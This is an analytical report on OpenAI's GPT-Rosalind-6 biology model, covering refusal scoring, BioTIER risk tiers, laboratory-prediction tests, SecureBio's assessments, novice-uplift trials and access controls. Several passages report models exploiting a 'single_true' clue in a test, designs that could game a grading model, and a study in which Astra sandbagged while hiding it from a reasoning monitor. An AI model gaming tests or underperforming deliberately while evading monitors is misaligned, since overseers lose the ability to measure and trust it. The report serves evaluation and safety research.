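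If the questions credited as refusals were dropped from the biorisk set, Astra would score 38 out of 44 (86.4%) and GPT-Rosalind-6 would score 47 out of 56 (83.9%). These scores are calculated from the inferred counts and were not published. They are closer together than either the raw scores or the adjusted ones, as they should be for two models with the same weights. Both are above 80%, so GPT-Rosalind-6 would pass by SecureBio's method as well as OpenAI's.

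The Astra card contains all three kinds of score for the virology questions. OpenAI's run gave 55.8% raw and 63.1% refusal-adjusted, and SecureBio measured a refusal-corrected 57.8% on a pre-release version. Much of the gap between 63.1% and 57.8% could come from differences in scoring rather than disagreement about how much virology the model knows.

None of the three methods works well when a refusal is incomplete. In one of SecureBio's protein-design tasks, the early GPT-5.5 began every attempt with a refusal, but often then suggested an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. SecureBio's corrected score excludes these attempts, along with any useful help they contained. OpenAI's adjusted score for the biorisk set counts both refusals and incomplete safe answers as complete successes.

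Weidener and Brkić (2026) report in *RefusalBench* that nine of 18 leading models sometimes hedged but still helped with dual-use research requests. A yes-or-no measure of refusal cannot detect these partial refusals.

### Whether the model refuses the right questions

GPT-Rosalind-6 refuses less often than Astra, perhaps because it answers harmless questions that Astra declined, or perhaps because it answers questions that it should decline. Results on the biorisk set cannot distinguish between these explanations, because OpenAI built the set to measure knowledge and it has no official list of questions that a model should refuse.

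Refusal rates are generally a poor way to rank models. Weidener and Brkić wrote 47 groups of three research prompts, with similar tasks in each group but different levels of risk (benign, borderline and dual-use). The 19 models they tested refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the prompts. They used Youden's J to measure how well each model told the risk levels apart. For refusals, this statistic is the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest score but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate.

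SecureBio's BioTIER is a larger test with the same aim. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts that 15 experts with PhDs wrote by hand, each of which had to win consensus approval in three rounds of review. They varied the tone, length and directness of the prompts so that a model could not succeed by refusing whenever it met an alarming word. The prompts fall into three risk tiers:

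- **Catastrophe Avoidance**, 249 prompts on a narrow range of the most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. A model should refuse these for everyone, with a possible exception for specially vetted biosecurity evaluators.
- **Biomedical dual-use research of concern**, 149 prompts on topics such as general methods of virus engineering. A model should refuse these for the general public and answer them for verified researchers.
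- **Related Biology**, 144 prompts on harmless biology, including basic or widely known facts about risky subjects. A model should answer these for anyone.

SecureBio combines the first two tiers into a score called BioTIER-refuse, the share of their 398 prompts that a model declines. BioTIER-permit is the share of third-tier prompts that it answers. A model gets a low refuse score if it refuses too little and a low permit score if it refuses too much. SecureBio reports both, so a developer cannot get a good result simply by making its model decline more.

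In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, refuse scores for 52 models ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Permit scores varied much less, and the lowest was 75%. The prompts that cautious models wrongly declined were usually borderline, such as basic questions about a dangerous subject, and seldom ordinary biology. These refusals looked like errors of judgement that a clearer definition of dangerous knowledge might reduce.

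Some newer models have been much stricter. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 a permit score of only 37.3% on 29 October 2026. A week later the permit score had risen to 56.7%, while the refuse score had stayed near 99%. Grok 4.7's refuse score fell from 88.5% to about 80% between early October and early November. SecureBio traced both changes to filters outside the models, which developers can adjust at any time after release. A refusal rate in a safety report, including GPT-Rosalind-6's 9.4%, therefore measures one configuration on one date.

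SecureBio designed the middle tier for products like GPT-Rosalind-6, whose customers are organisations that OpenAI has reviewed. BioTIER is not among the addendum's eight tests of biological and chemical risk, but its tiers offer a clear standard for what the model should refuse. Ideally, GPT-Rosalind-6 would refuse all 249 prompts in the top tier and answer the other 293. Astra, which is open to the public, should refuse the middle tier too. If GPT-Rosalind-6's extra answers came from the middle tier, OpenAI would have moved the refusal boundary as SecureBio recommends. Extra answers in the top tier would be a safety failure, however carefully OpenAI had chosen its customers.

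The combined refuse score would not show this difference. A model that perfectly followed the recommendations for verified researchers would decline 249 of the 398 prompts and score 62.6%, which looks poor compared with the strictest public models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar refuse score, 64.6%, for another developer's model. But Beam declined 62.9% of the most dangerous prompts and 67.3% of the dual-use ones, so it was slightly stricter with research that SecureBio would open to verified scientists than with topics SecureBio would close to almost everyone.

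## Predictions checked against unpublished laboratory results

The question sets help OpenAI decide whether a model is High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI uses the other four tests in the addendum to judge whether a model is close to Critical, the level at which it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat. In these tests, the model receives data from a biological experiment and has to predict results it has not seen. Scientists have already done the experiments, so OpenAI can compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

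OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra card that three of the four tests use unpublished data from scientific collaborators. A model cannot have memorised those results, so it has to work them out from its knowledge of biology and the data it receives. Exam-style questions would be weak evidence of this kind of ability, because language models learn from much of the published scientific literature and may answer correctly from memory, which is of limited help to someone trying to make something new. Laboratory measurements also provide answers that don't depend on a grader's opinion.

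OpenAI thinks the main obstacles to reaching the Critical level include coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens. The four tests are about design. To keep refusals from lowering the scores, OpenAI also reports results from a helpful-only version of Astra on the three tests with unpublished data.

### What the model has to predict

The AAV test comes from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that engineers this virus for gene therapy. Researchers alter the virus's protein shell to improve it as a carrier, but many altered shells fail to "package" (assemble with genetic material inside). The model receives 5,000 variants with their measured packaging scores and predicts the scores of another 1,100. A variant scores 0 if it packages as well as the natural virus, 1 if it packages twice as well and −1 if it packages half as well.

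OpenAI marks the predictions by Spearman rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the variants, from worst to best, with the measured order. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If no variants tie, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of variants and *d* is the difference between a variant's predicted and measured ranks. If there were only four variants and the model put the top two in the wrong order, Σ*d*² would be 2 and the correlation would be 0.8.

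Memorisation is harder to rule out for the AAV test than for the other three, because OpenAI does not describe the AAV data as unpublished and the model can search the web during the test.

SHP2 is a well-studied human protein that is not a biological threat. OpenAI uses predictions about it as a proxy for skills that could support harmful protein design. Velocity Bio, a company that develops laboratory tests for drug discovery, measured how well 411 altered versions of SHP2 worked under three sets of conditions. Each version had one amino acid (a building block of proteins) changed. OpenAI gives the model about half of the measurements and has it predict the rest. The best-studied changes are not among those to be predicted, so that a model cannot look up or recall the answers. Several of the altered proteins are surprisingly active, so a model that assumed every change does damage would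 make errors.

The measure for SHP2 is *R*², averaged over the three sets of conditions. By its usual definition, it compares the model's errors with those of someone who predicts the average value every time:

*R*² = 1 − (model's total squared error) / (total squared error from always predicting the average)

Perfect predictions score 1. A model that does no better than the average scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

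The coronavirus test measures how well the model predicts which animals' cells a virus can enter. Some coronaviruses, including the one that causes COVID-19, enter cells by attaching their spike protein to ACE2, a protein on the cell's surface. An academic collaborator had measured cell entry for three previously uncharacterised bat coronaviruses, paired with 35 versions of ACE2 from mammals. The model predicts and ranks the measurements that OpenAI has held back, and receives a composite score, where higher is better. OpenAI says the original experiment posed minimal risk. The researchers used existing spike proteins without new mutations and put them on "pseudoviruses", stand-in particles that cannot reproduce.

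The co-evolution test uses data on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and the plasmids that bacteria carry, which put pressure on each other to change. Researchers sequenced both every day for 30 days. At the day 1 checkpoint, the model receives only that day's data and predicts which mutations will appear later. At day 2 it receives two days of data, and so on. It gives a numerical estimate of how likely each possible mutation is.

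OpenAI scores these forecasts by negative log-likelihood, and lower scores are better. The penalty for a mutation that appeared is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to it. This penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, about 2.3 for one in ten and about 6.9 for one in a thousand.

### The scores

Astra reached none of the four thresholds, as the table shows.

| Test | Measure | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, helpful-only version |
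|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 | – |
| SHP2 function | Mean *R*² | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

Astra came closest to the threshold on AAV, with a rank correlation of 0.528 against 0.600. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, that means it would put about 68% of randomly chosen pairs of variants in the right order, compared with about 71% at the threshold. A simple prediction method based on ESM-2, a freely available protein model, scored 0.288, or about 60% of pairs. Astra's shortfall is small in practical terms but probably not due to luck, since the margin of error with 1,100 variants is only about 0.05 either way.

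The shortfall on SHP2 is larger. Astra's squared error was 60% of what always predicting the average would have given, and it would have to fall to 40% to reach the threshold. The shortfall on co-evolution is larger still. If OpenAI averages the penalty over the mutations that appeared, a score of 9.40 means giving each one about a 1 in 12,000 chance, while Astra's 13.13 means about 1 in 500,000. A model that gave equal probability to 500,000 candidate mutations would score the same, so depending on how many candidates there were, Astra may have done little better than guess.

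OpenAI's previous general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.529 on AAV and 0.43 on cell entry, so Astra made no progress on either. Astra did improve on Sol's SHP2 score of 0.30, closing a third of the gap to the threshold.

GPT-Rosalind-6 should do about as well as Astra on these tests, because it has the same weights and refusals seem to make little difference to the scores. The helpful-only version of Astra did slightly better than ordinary Astra on two tests and slightly worse on SHP2, and GPT-Rosalind-6 falls between those two versions in how often it refuses. This expectation fits the High rating that Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports.

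OpenAI may have rerun the tests for the addendum or reused Astra's results. It clearly tested GPT-Rosalind-6 separately on the biorisk questions, where the two models' results differ. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, however, it reused GPT-5.5's rating for AI self-improvement, because the extra biology training was unrelated to that category. Reusing Astra's results would be easier to defend for GPT-Rosalind-6, which had no extra training. A new run would mainly show how much the scores vary by chance.

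### How OpenAI set the thresholds

Most of the thresholds for the High level come from experts who took the same tests. For the Critical level, OpenAI relied more on judgement. It based the thresholds for SHP2, cell entry and co-evolution on rounds of internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says each is difficult to set. For AAV, it cites guidance from internal and external experts but doesn't mention the survey. It calls all four thresholds preliminary and expects to change them and the methods as it learns more.

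Nobody has seen what a model above these thresholds could do. An expert can say that an *R*² of 0.60 would be impressive, but it is much harder to say why a model at 0.60 could help someone design a dangerous pathogen while a model at 0.50 could not. Fourteen informed opinions on that question are better than none, but they are untested.

A prediction threshold can also be too high for any model to reach, including a dangerous one, because laboratory measurements contain noise that no model can predict. If two repeats of the same experiment correlate at 0.5, even a model that knew the true value for every protein could expect an *R*² of only about 0.5. The SHP2 threshold can therefore be reached only if repeated measurements correlate at 0.60 or more. The AAV threshold is a correlation, and the highest possible correlation is roughly the square root of the correlation between repeats, so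 repeats would have to correlate at only about 0.36. Astra and Sol's nearly identical AAV scores could mean that both are close to some limit, either in the data or in the methods they used, but two models are too few to tell.

The co-evolution threshold has a firmer basis because OpenAI also used a statistical baseline, which predicts mutations from the genes, regions and exact changes that recurred in other lines of the experiment. The model, however, appears to receive only data from the line it is predicting. If so, it could reason well about evolution and still miss the threshold because it has less information than the baseline.

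A threshold that is too low leads OpenAI to apply unnecessary protections, while one that is too high could lead it to release a Critical model with safeguards meant for a High one. OpenAI generally errs towards protection, as when it counts refusals as correct answers. It is hard to judge whether it did so here without knowing what the 14 experts recommended and how much they disagreed.

### The two tests OpenAI retired

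The thresholds for two older tests show how unsettled these judgements are. OpenAI used both tests on GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in June and on Astra in September, then retired them.

In the protein-binding test, a model sees five similar proteins designed to attach to the same spot on a target. Only one attached in the laboratory, and the model has to identify it without being told how many of the five work. OpenAI chose candidates with high confidence scores from AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, so a model could not succeed by relying on those scores.

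The DNA-design test has 550 tasks, 50 for each of 11 transcription factors, which are proteins that bind to DNA and help control genes. In each task, the model tries to change a random DNA sequence so that one of these proteins binds to it strongly. OpenAI compares the result with that of Ledidi, a free design program, and reports how often the model does better.

| Retired test | Threshold in the June card | Threshold in the September card | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
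|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein binding | 50% | 30% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| DNA design, wins over Ledidi | 80% | 90% | 13.7% | 11.27% |

In the June card, OpenAI justified the 50% threshold on the grounds that biological projects have many steps and errors compound. A five-step project, for example, succeeds only about 3% of the time if each step works half the time, but 59% of the time if each step works 90% of the time. On this view, a model becomes worrying only when it is right fairly often. Three months later, OpenAI wrote that it had used a 30% threshold "in the past", based on a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgement of its own specialists. It gave the same basis for the 90% threshold in DNA design, and added that Ledidi is a simple and widely available program, so a model would have to beat it nearly every time to be a real change.

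OpenAI may have revised the thresholds between the two cards, perhaps after the survey. The new protein-binding threshold is easier for a model to reach, and so more cautious, while the new DNA-design threshold is harder to reach. Neither change affected Astra's rating, because its scores were far below both the old and new thresholds.

OpenAI retired the protein-binding test partly because the test environment contained a clue. The name of one setting included "single_true", and some unfinished versions of the model worked out from it that exactly one protein in each set was a binder. A model that knows there is one binder among five proteins can guess correctly 20% of the time, compared with the test's threshold of 30%. Without the clue, there are 32 possible combinations of binders and non-binders, so random guessing succeeds only about 3% of the time if OpenAI requires the exact combination.

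The DNA-design test had a different weakness because nobody made the DNA or measured whether anything attached to it. OpenAI instead graded the designs with BPNet, a family of models that predict binding, so a design could score well by exploiting one of BPNet's mistakes. OpenAI expected it to become harder to tell whether stronger models were getting better at biology or just better at imitating those mistakes. The new tests avoid this problem by checking predictions against laboratory measurements.

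### From low scores to a rating below Critical

OpenAI concluded that Astra was not Critical because it reached none of the four thresholds. The reasoning is clearest for SHP2, where the model receives half of the measurements and has to fill in the rest. This is a more limited task than designing something new, and OpenAI argues that a model that does poorly on it probably has limited ability to design too.

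This argument works well if the test is an easier version of the dangerous task, but it may not be. To score well on SHP2, a model must predict the effects of about 200 small changes with some precision. A designer can propose many candidates, test them in a laboratory and keep whichever works, and so can succeed with predictions that are often wrong. Designers can also use specialised software to make up for a general model's weaknesses.

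In protein design, a low test score was a poor guide to how soon OpenAI's models would be useful. Astra scored 0.0% on the retired protein-binding test, with or without refusals. Less than three months after the Astra card, OpenAI had laboratory evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs could bind to their targets. These results don't contradict each other. GPT-6.2 is a later model, and specialised models helped to supply the sequences and select candidates for testing. The test was also unusually hard because it required telling one working protein from four near-copies, and a model that called all five proteins binders every time would score zero even if it knew a lot about binding.

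The four tests are also narrow. They involve one virus shell, one human protein, three coronaviruses and one system of phages and plasmids. The coronavirus test includes at most 105 pairings of a virus with a version of ACE2, and results from three viruses may not hold for others. OpenAI acknowledges that the coronavirus experiment is less directly relevant to a threat than the problem it is a proxy for, and that phages do not infect people. OpenAI is working with outside specialists to update the data and to cover more ways a model could create risk.

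The Critical definition includes coming up with an idea for a new threat and carrying out a whole project autonomously with the right equipment, but none of the four tests measures either ability. None of them covers chemistry either, although the rating applies to biological and chemical capabilities together. OpenAI concentrates on biology because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the biology results as indicators for the whole category.

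Even for the skills they measure, the tests show only the least the model can do. OpenAI notes that better prompts, further training, more time or different tools could bring out abilities that its tests missed. According to Infobae, the addendum similarly cautions that the tests measure specific capabilities and do not fully examine the model's capacity to cause biological harm. A model might also do worse on purpose when it recognises a test, as thezvi suspects of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also tests a helpful-only model, but this rules out refusals as an explanation for low scores more convincingly than it rules out deliberate underperformance.

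These objections weaken the evidence from the low scores but do not make it worthless. Astra fell well short on three different kinds of problem, and the helpful-only results make it unlikely that refusals were the reason. If the model could already reason about unfamiliar biology as well as a leading expert, at least one of the scores would probably reflect it. The results fit OpenAI's rating, but they give little indication of how far below Critical the model is.

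OpenAI kept a set of tests for Critical capability in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published 18 days after the release of GPT-Rosalind-6. In a review of that card, thezvi describes small net progress on the tests but notes that one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in the new model. SecureBio found mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological capability. Evaluators who use different tests can evidently reach different conclusions about the same model, which is a reason not to rely on four datasets alone. OpenAI appears to expect that a future model will reach Critical in biology. It wrote in the GPT-6.2 card that it was beginning to prepare for such a model and was developing four scenarios to help it decide which threats to plan for and which safeguards it would need.

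## Outside testing, a correction and studies with people

The results in the addendum come from OpenAI's own tests, and there is no public evidence that anyone outside the company tested GPT-Rosalind-6. The addendum lists no external evaluation among its biology tests, although OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a section on an external evaluation.

Someone may have tested the model privately. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, dated 29 May 2026, that it was extending GPT-Rosalind to vetted biodefence developers and US government partners, who could run their own tests without publishing the results. Restricted access doesn't rule out published testing. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a limited set of trusted organisations, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes its testing of the model before and after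 that release.

The closest public substitute is SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, which has the same weights as GPT-Rosalind-6.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio is a nonprofit research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that studies catastrophic biological risks and ways to reduce them. For every model it assesses, it follows published principles that build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. In its reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio says OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the models, but that SecureBio kept control of its methods. OpenAI still decides which versions SecureBio receives and when.

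OpenAI gave SecureBio a pre-release version of Astra for measuring capability, a helpful-only version (SecureBio calls these "railfree") and two versions with safeguards. SecureBio tested the models' biological knowledge, performance on long computer-based tasks and refusals, and its experts also questioned them by hand. The classifiers were off during the capability tests so that they would not hide what the model could do.

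The table gives the main knowledge scores. All are refusal-corrected, so they leave out the questions a model declined.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | about 54% | 57.8% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| World-Class Biology | 67.6% | 59.2% (first published as 61.6%) |

Astra's virology score was the highest SecureBio had seen at the time. The average for human experts is 21.6% on SecureBio's latest chart, slightly below the 22.1% that OpenAI cites. On a revised version of the test that is harder to pass using shortcuts, Astra scored 57.7%, almost the same as on the original, so shortcuts probably don't explain its lead over the experts.

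The all-or-nothing scoring makes that lead look larger than it would on an ordinary exam. If mistakes on different statements are unrelated, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time would get full marks on about 22% of five-statement questions, while someone who is right 90% of the time would get full marks on 59%, nearly three times as many.

On the other two tests, Astra did no better than Sol. Astra's score on World-Class Biology was also close to that of GPT-5.5, which got about 59% and was the basis for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Similarly, GPT-Rosalind-6 showed no clear gain over its predecessor on the biorisk questions. Several of these tests may have little room left to show improvement, since Sol had already scored higher than any individual expert on all four knowledge tests SecureBio gave it.

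SecureBio found more progress on long tasks. In ReproBAIT, a model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. The helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, against 69% for Sol on the same six tasks. SecureBio had earlier reported an average of 82% for Sol, presumably on a different selection of tasks, so comparing Astra's score with that figure would show almost no improvement. Astra was also the first model SecureBio tested that could design plausible proteins within the time and computing limits of its protein-design task. But on a hazardous task that versions with safeguards refuse, the helpful-only versions of Astra and Sol scored practically the same, 0.728 and 0.726.

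### The World-Class Biology correction

World-Class Biology tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have. The model writes its own answers instead of choosing from a list. OpenAI originally gave Astra's score as 61.6%. On 30 October 2026, the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI corrected the score in the Astra card to 59.2%. Infobae reports that OpenAI made the correction because Astra had been able to search the web during the test and the models in the comparison had not.

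Astra gained only 2.4 points with web search, even though searching could help a great deal on a knowledge test. The questions may be so specialised that the answers are hard to find online, as SecureBio intended. The gain could also be partly chance.

After the correction, Astra trails Sol by 8.4 points instead of 6.0. Nobody has publicly explained why the newer model does worse. Astra may have declined more of the questions it could easily have answered, which would lower its score without any loss of knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra scored even lower, so a lasting change in OpenAI's models is more likely than a quirk of one test run.

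The correction gives no reason to change the rating of either Astra or GPT-Rosalind-6, because OpenAI has no threshold for this test and the new score makes the models look slightly less capable. It matters mainly as an example of how easily test conditions can distort a comparison. A real user would often have web search, so the original score of 61.6% may be closer to the performance that user would get, but it shouldn't have been compared with scores from models tested without it.

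### How far the assessment applies to GPT-Rosalind-6

SecureBio's capability scores for Astra should apply to GPT-Rosalind-6 with little change. The two products have the same knowledge, and a refusal-corrected score removes most of the effect of their different refusal boundaries. A small difference could remain because GPT-Rosalind-6 would answer some questions that Astra declined. The pre-release version of Astra that SecureBio tested may also have differed from the released version.

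OpenAI's own run of the virology questions gives an idea of the size of the effect. Astra got 55.8% right and refused about 7%, which comes to 60.2% by SecureBio's method. If GPT-Rosalind-6 answered nearly all the questions and did equally well on those Astra refused, its raw score would be about 60%.

The helpful-only version's scores are a less direct guide, because GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses some requests. They are best read as showing what someone might get from GPT-Rosalind-6 if its refusals failed completely.

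SecureBio's findings about refusals and safeguards do not apply to GPT-Rosalind-6, because they describe which requests Astra refuses and the filters around it, both of which OpenAI can change for approved customers without changing the weights. The most useful outside test of GPT-Rosalind-6 would measure whether it still refuses the most dangerous requests now that it answers more of the others. SecureBio's BioTIER test could measure this. SecureBio ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol after that model's limited release, but no BioTIER result for GPT-Rosalind-6 is public.

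Astra's ability to hide deliberate mistakes affects how much any of these scores can be trusted. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, whereas it had caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such underperformance if Astra attempted it. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested Astra and found abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would. An outside evaluator therefore can't rule out deliberate underperformance in a biology test by reading the reasoning of Astra or GPT-Rosalind-6, though neither result is evidence that Astra held back in one.

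### Missing refusals in an early GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's December 2026 report on GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, describes a weakness that outside testing found. SecureBio received early access on 26 October and tested one class of hazardous request with the classifiers off. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every such request under these conditions, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only about one in fifty. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI on 30 October. A week later OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November.

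An ordinary user would not have noticed the problem, because the full safeguards still blocked the requests. SecureBio found it only by switching off one layer of protection and examining the layer underneath. SecureBio points out that attackers may get past classifiers and that a developer may turn them off for trusted users. A company that relaxes its filters for approved laboratories then depends on the refusals trained into the model, which can weaken from one version to the next without any visible sign.

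GPT-Rosalind-6 has the weights of GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.2 Astra, so it probably did not inherit this fault. But OpenAI deliberately changed which requests the model refuses, so GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on these requests does not show that GPT-Rosalind-6 would match it. To find out, someone would have to repeat the test on GPT-Rosalind-6 with its own settings.

### Studies of whether AI helps novices

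OpenAI defines its High level by how much a model helps a novice. Benchmarks don't measure this, because they test what a model can answer when given a well-written question. To measure it, researchers have to give the model to novices and compare them with people who don't have it. Biosecurity researchers call the difference "uplift".

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study of this kind by a team from the AI data company Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley. Some novices had access to several language models, and a control group had only the internet. Both groups worked on computer-based problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

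That ratio starts from a low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the study, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices got most of the problems wrong even with AI. Those rounded figures give a ratio of only about 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model that combines the task sets differently. The post also objects that nobody in the study did any laboratory work, and that the results were noisiest on the only task its author considers a real test of dual-use ability.

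Zhang's team also found that the models often did better alone than the novices using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the assisted novices scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the latest models score between 55% and 61% by themselves. The comparison is not quite fair, because the novices used older models. Still, novices evidently miss some of the help a model can provide. They may ask the wrong question, leave out an important detail or reject a correct answer. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how much a model would help a beginner.

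Almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models, despite the safeguards in place at the time. OpenAI has since strengthened its refusals considerably, so repeating the study with Astra might give a different result.

Active Site, another nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial in an actual laboratory in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with little experience of biology and randomly assigned them to use the internet with or without AI models. Over eight weeks they attempted tasks related to producing a virus. Four people in the AI group completed all the core tasks, compared with five in the control group. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result.

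The result surprised some people because the models had already done well on written tests. One of the trial's researchers recalls, in a post published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Only nine people finished, so the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The AI group had about 77 people and the control group about 76. By a standard approximation, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by more than three quarters to nearly tripling it. They make an effect as large as Zhang's fourfold difference unlikely, at least for those tasks and models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that completing the whole sequence required success at three core tasks, so the chances multiply. If participants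 had a 40% chance at each task, for example, about 6% would complete all three. Around half the participants succeeded at individual tasks, which made differences between the groups easier to detect on those tasks.

Whether the trial's result applies to newer models depends on why the AI group did no better. One explanation is that the novices lacked practical skill that no written advice could supply. If so, a more knowledgeable model would not help much, and the result might hold for Astra. The other explanation is that the advice was bad. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models often quickly produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

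*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and the think tank RAND, analyzed the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. It also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, which makes the trial weaker evidence about GPT-Rosalind-6 than about the models of 2025. The analysis does not show that novices would now succeed, because it included no new laboratory work.

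In the Astra card, OpenAI says that it also considers earlier laboratory studies of uplift, and that further ones "may ultimately change" its conclusion that Astra should be treated as High. A large trial in which Astra gave novices no meaningful help would be better evidence against the High rating than a low score on any of the four question sets. No such trial of Astra or GPT-Rosalind-6 is public.

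Trials with novices would also leave out most of the people who will use GPT-Rosalind-6. Its approved users are mainly trained scientists, who might get much more from the same model because they can recognise a bad answer and already have the practical skills that the trial's participants lacked. SecureBio's experts questioned the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol and thought it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, although it still needed human input because its judgement was limited. That assessment was the opinion of a few specialists, and there was no control group.

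## Who may use the model and what safeguards apply

Trained scientists may get more out of GPT-Rosalind-6 than novices would, so its safety depends heavily on which scientists can use it. OpenAI describes its rules in system cards, an application form and help pages. These documents are good evidence of what the company requires, but much weaker evidence of how carefully it checks applicants or how often it catches misuse.

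### How an organisation gets access

Infobae reports that applicants must satisfy OpenAI that they have a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, good governance, and control over who uses it. OpenAI used the same criteria for GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

OpenAI's *Request access*, an application form from the research preview, explains what the company meant by good governance. Applicants needed a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by their own staff, and a named person responsible for safety. They also had to protect accounts from takeover and withdraw access promptly from people who no longer needed it. The person submitting the form showed a government ID and certified that the answers were accurate.

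Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening. According to the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card, these checks help confirm that an applicant is genuine and keep out organisations whose activity would be hard to trace to anyone. Reviewing the proposal alone would not be enough, because a shell company could describe an excellent research project.

A scientist can apply on an employer's behalf. According to OpenAI's help page, the applicant describes the research and the intended use, and OpenAI reviews them. An owner or administrator of the organisation's account must then accept the terms and authorise activation.

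After approval, customers must restrict the model to authorised users and have a qualified person review its output before it informs an experiment, a publication or a major decision. This review mainly protects against honest mistakes and does little against deliberate misuse, since someone planning harm would not submit the output for review.

Customers may use the model only for internal work. They may not share login details or build the model into a product for outsiders. For version 5.5, OpenAI also required them to train new users and to give each person only the access needed for their job. It probably kept those rules for version 6, although Infobae does not list them.

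After OpenAI reviews an organisation, the organisation largely decides which of its people can use the model. In an Enterprise workspace (the account that a large customer's staff share), an administrator turns on GPT-Rosalind only for a chosen group. An administrator can give someone access by mistake, because one person can hold several roles and a role that grants access overrides one that withholds it. OpenAI therefore advises administrators to check every role a person has.

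### Government bodies and university laboratories

Government bodies apply through a separate route, which OpenAI limits to approved uses in biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. OpenAI announced this route in May together with Rosalind Biodefense, a programme that sponsors access for developers of defensive tools.

The work OpenAI described in that announcement is defensive, but understanding a threat can require some of the knowledge that would help someone create one. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses AI to help design medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to use GPT-Rosalind in screening altered enzymes, partly to characterise emerging biological threats. Work done for an approved purpose can therefore still involve potentially harmful biology.

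OpenAI introduced the Rosalind Academic Plan, a separate access route for university laboratories, two weeks before it released GPT-Rosalind-6 (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, 15 October 2026). Laboratories that pass the selection and checks get up to 30 free ChatGPT Business seats for up to 12 months, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind*, 2026).

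The plan covers laboratories at US universities. The head of a laboratory, or someone the laboratory designates, applies for access and manages it. OpenAI warns that its security and privacy arrangements for Enterprise customers do not automatically apply to these laboratories. Students and visiting researchers come and go, so a university laboratory may have to remove users more often than a company does.

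Infobae reports that OpenAI kept version 5.5's eligibility requirements for GPT-Rosalind-6, including those of the academic plan. OpenAI had already expanded access by opening it to other countries in June and adding the academic plan in October.

### Research, Discovery and where the model runs

OpenAI reviews each organisation's application for GPT-Rosalind and assigns those it approves to one of two tiers. Only the Research tier, which is for "frontier biological work", includes access to GPT-Rosalind-6. The Discovery tier is for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. A Discovery customer that wants the newer model has to go through another review.

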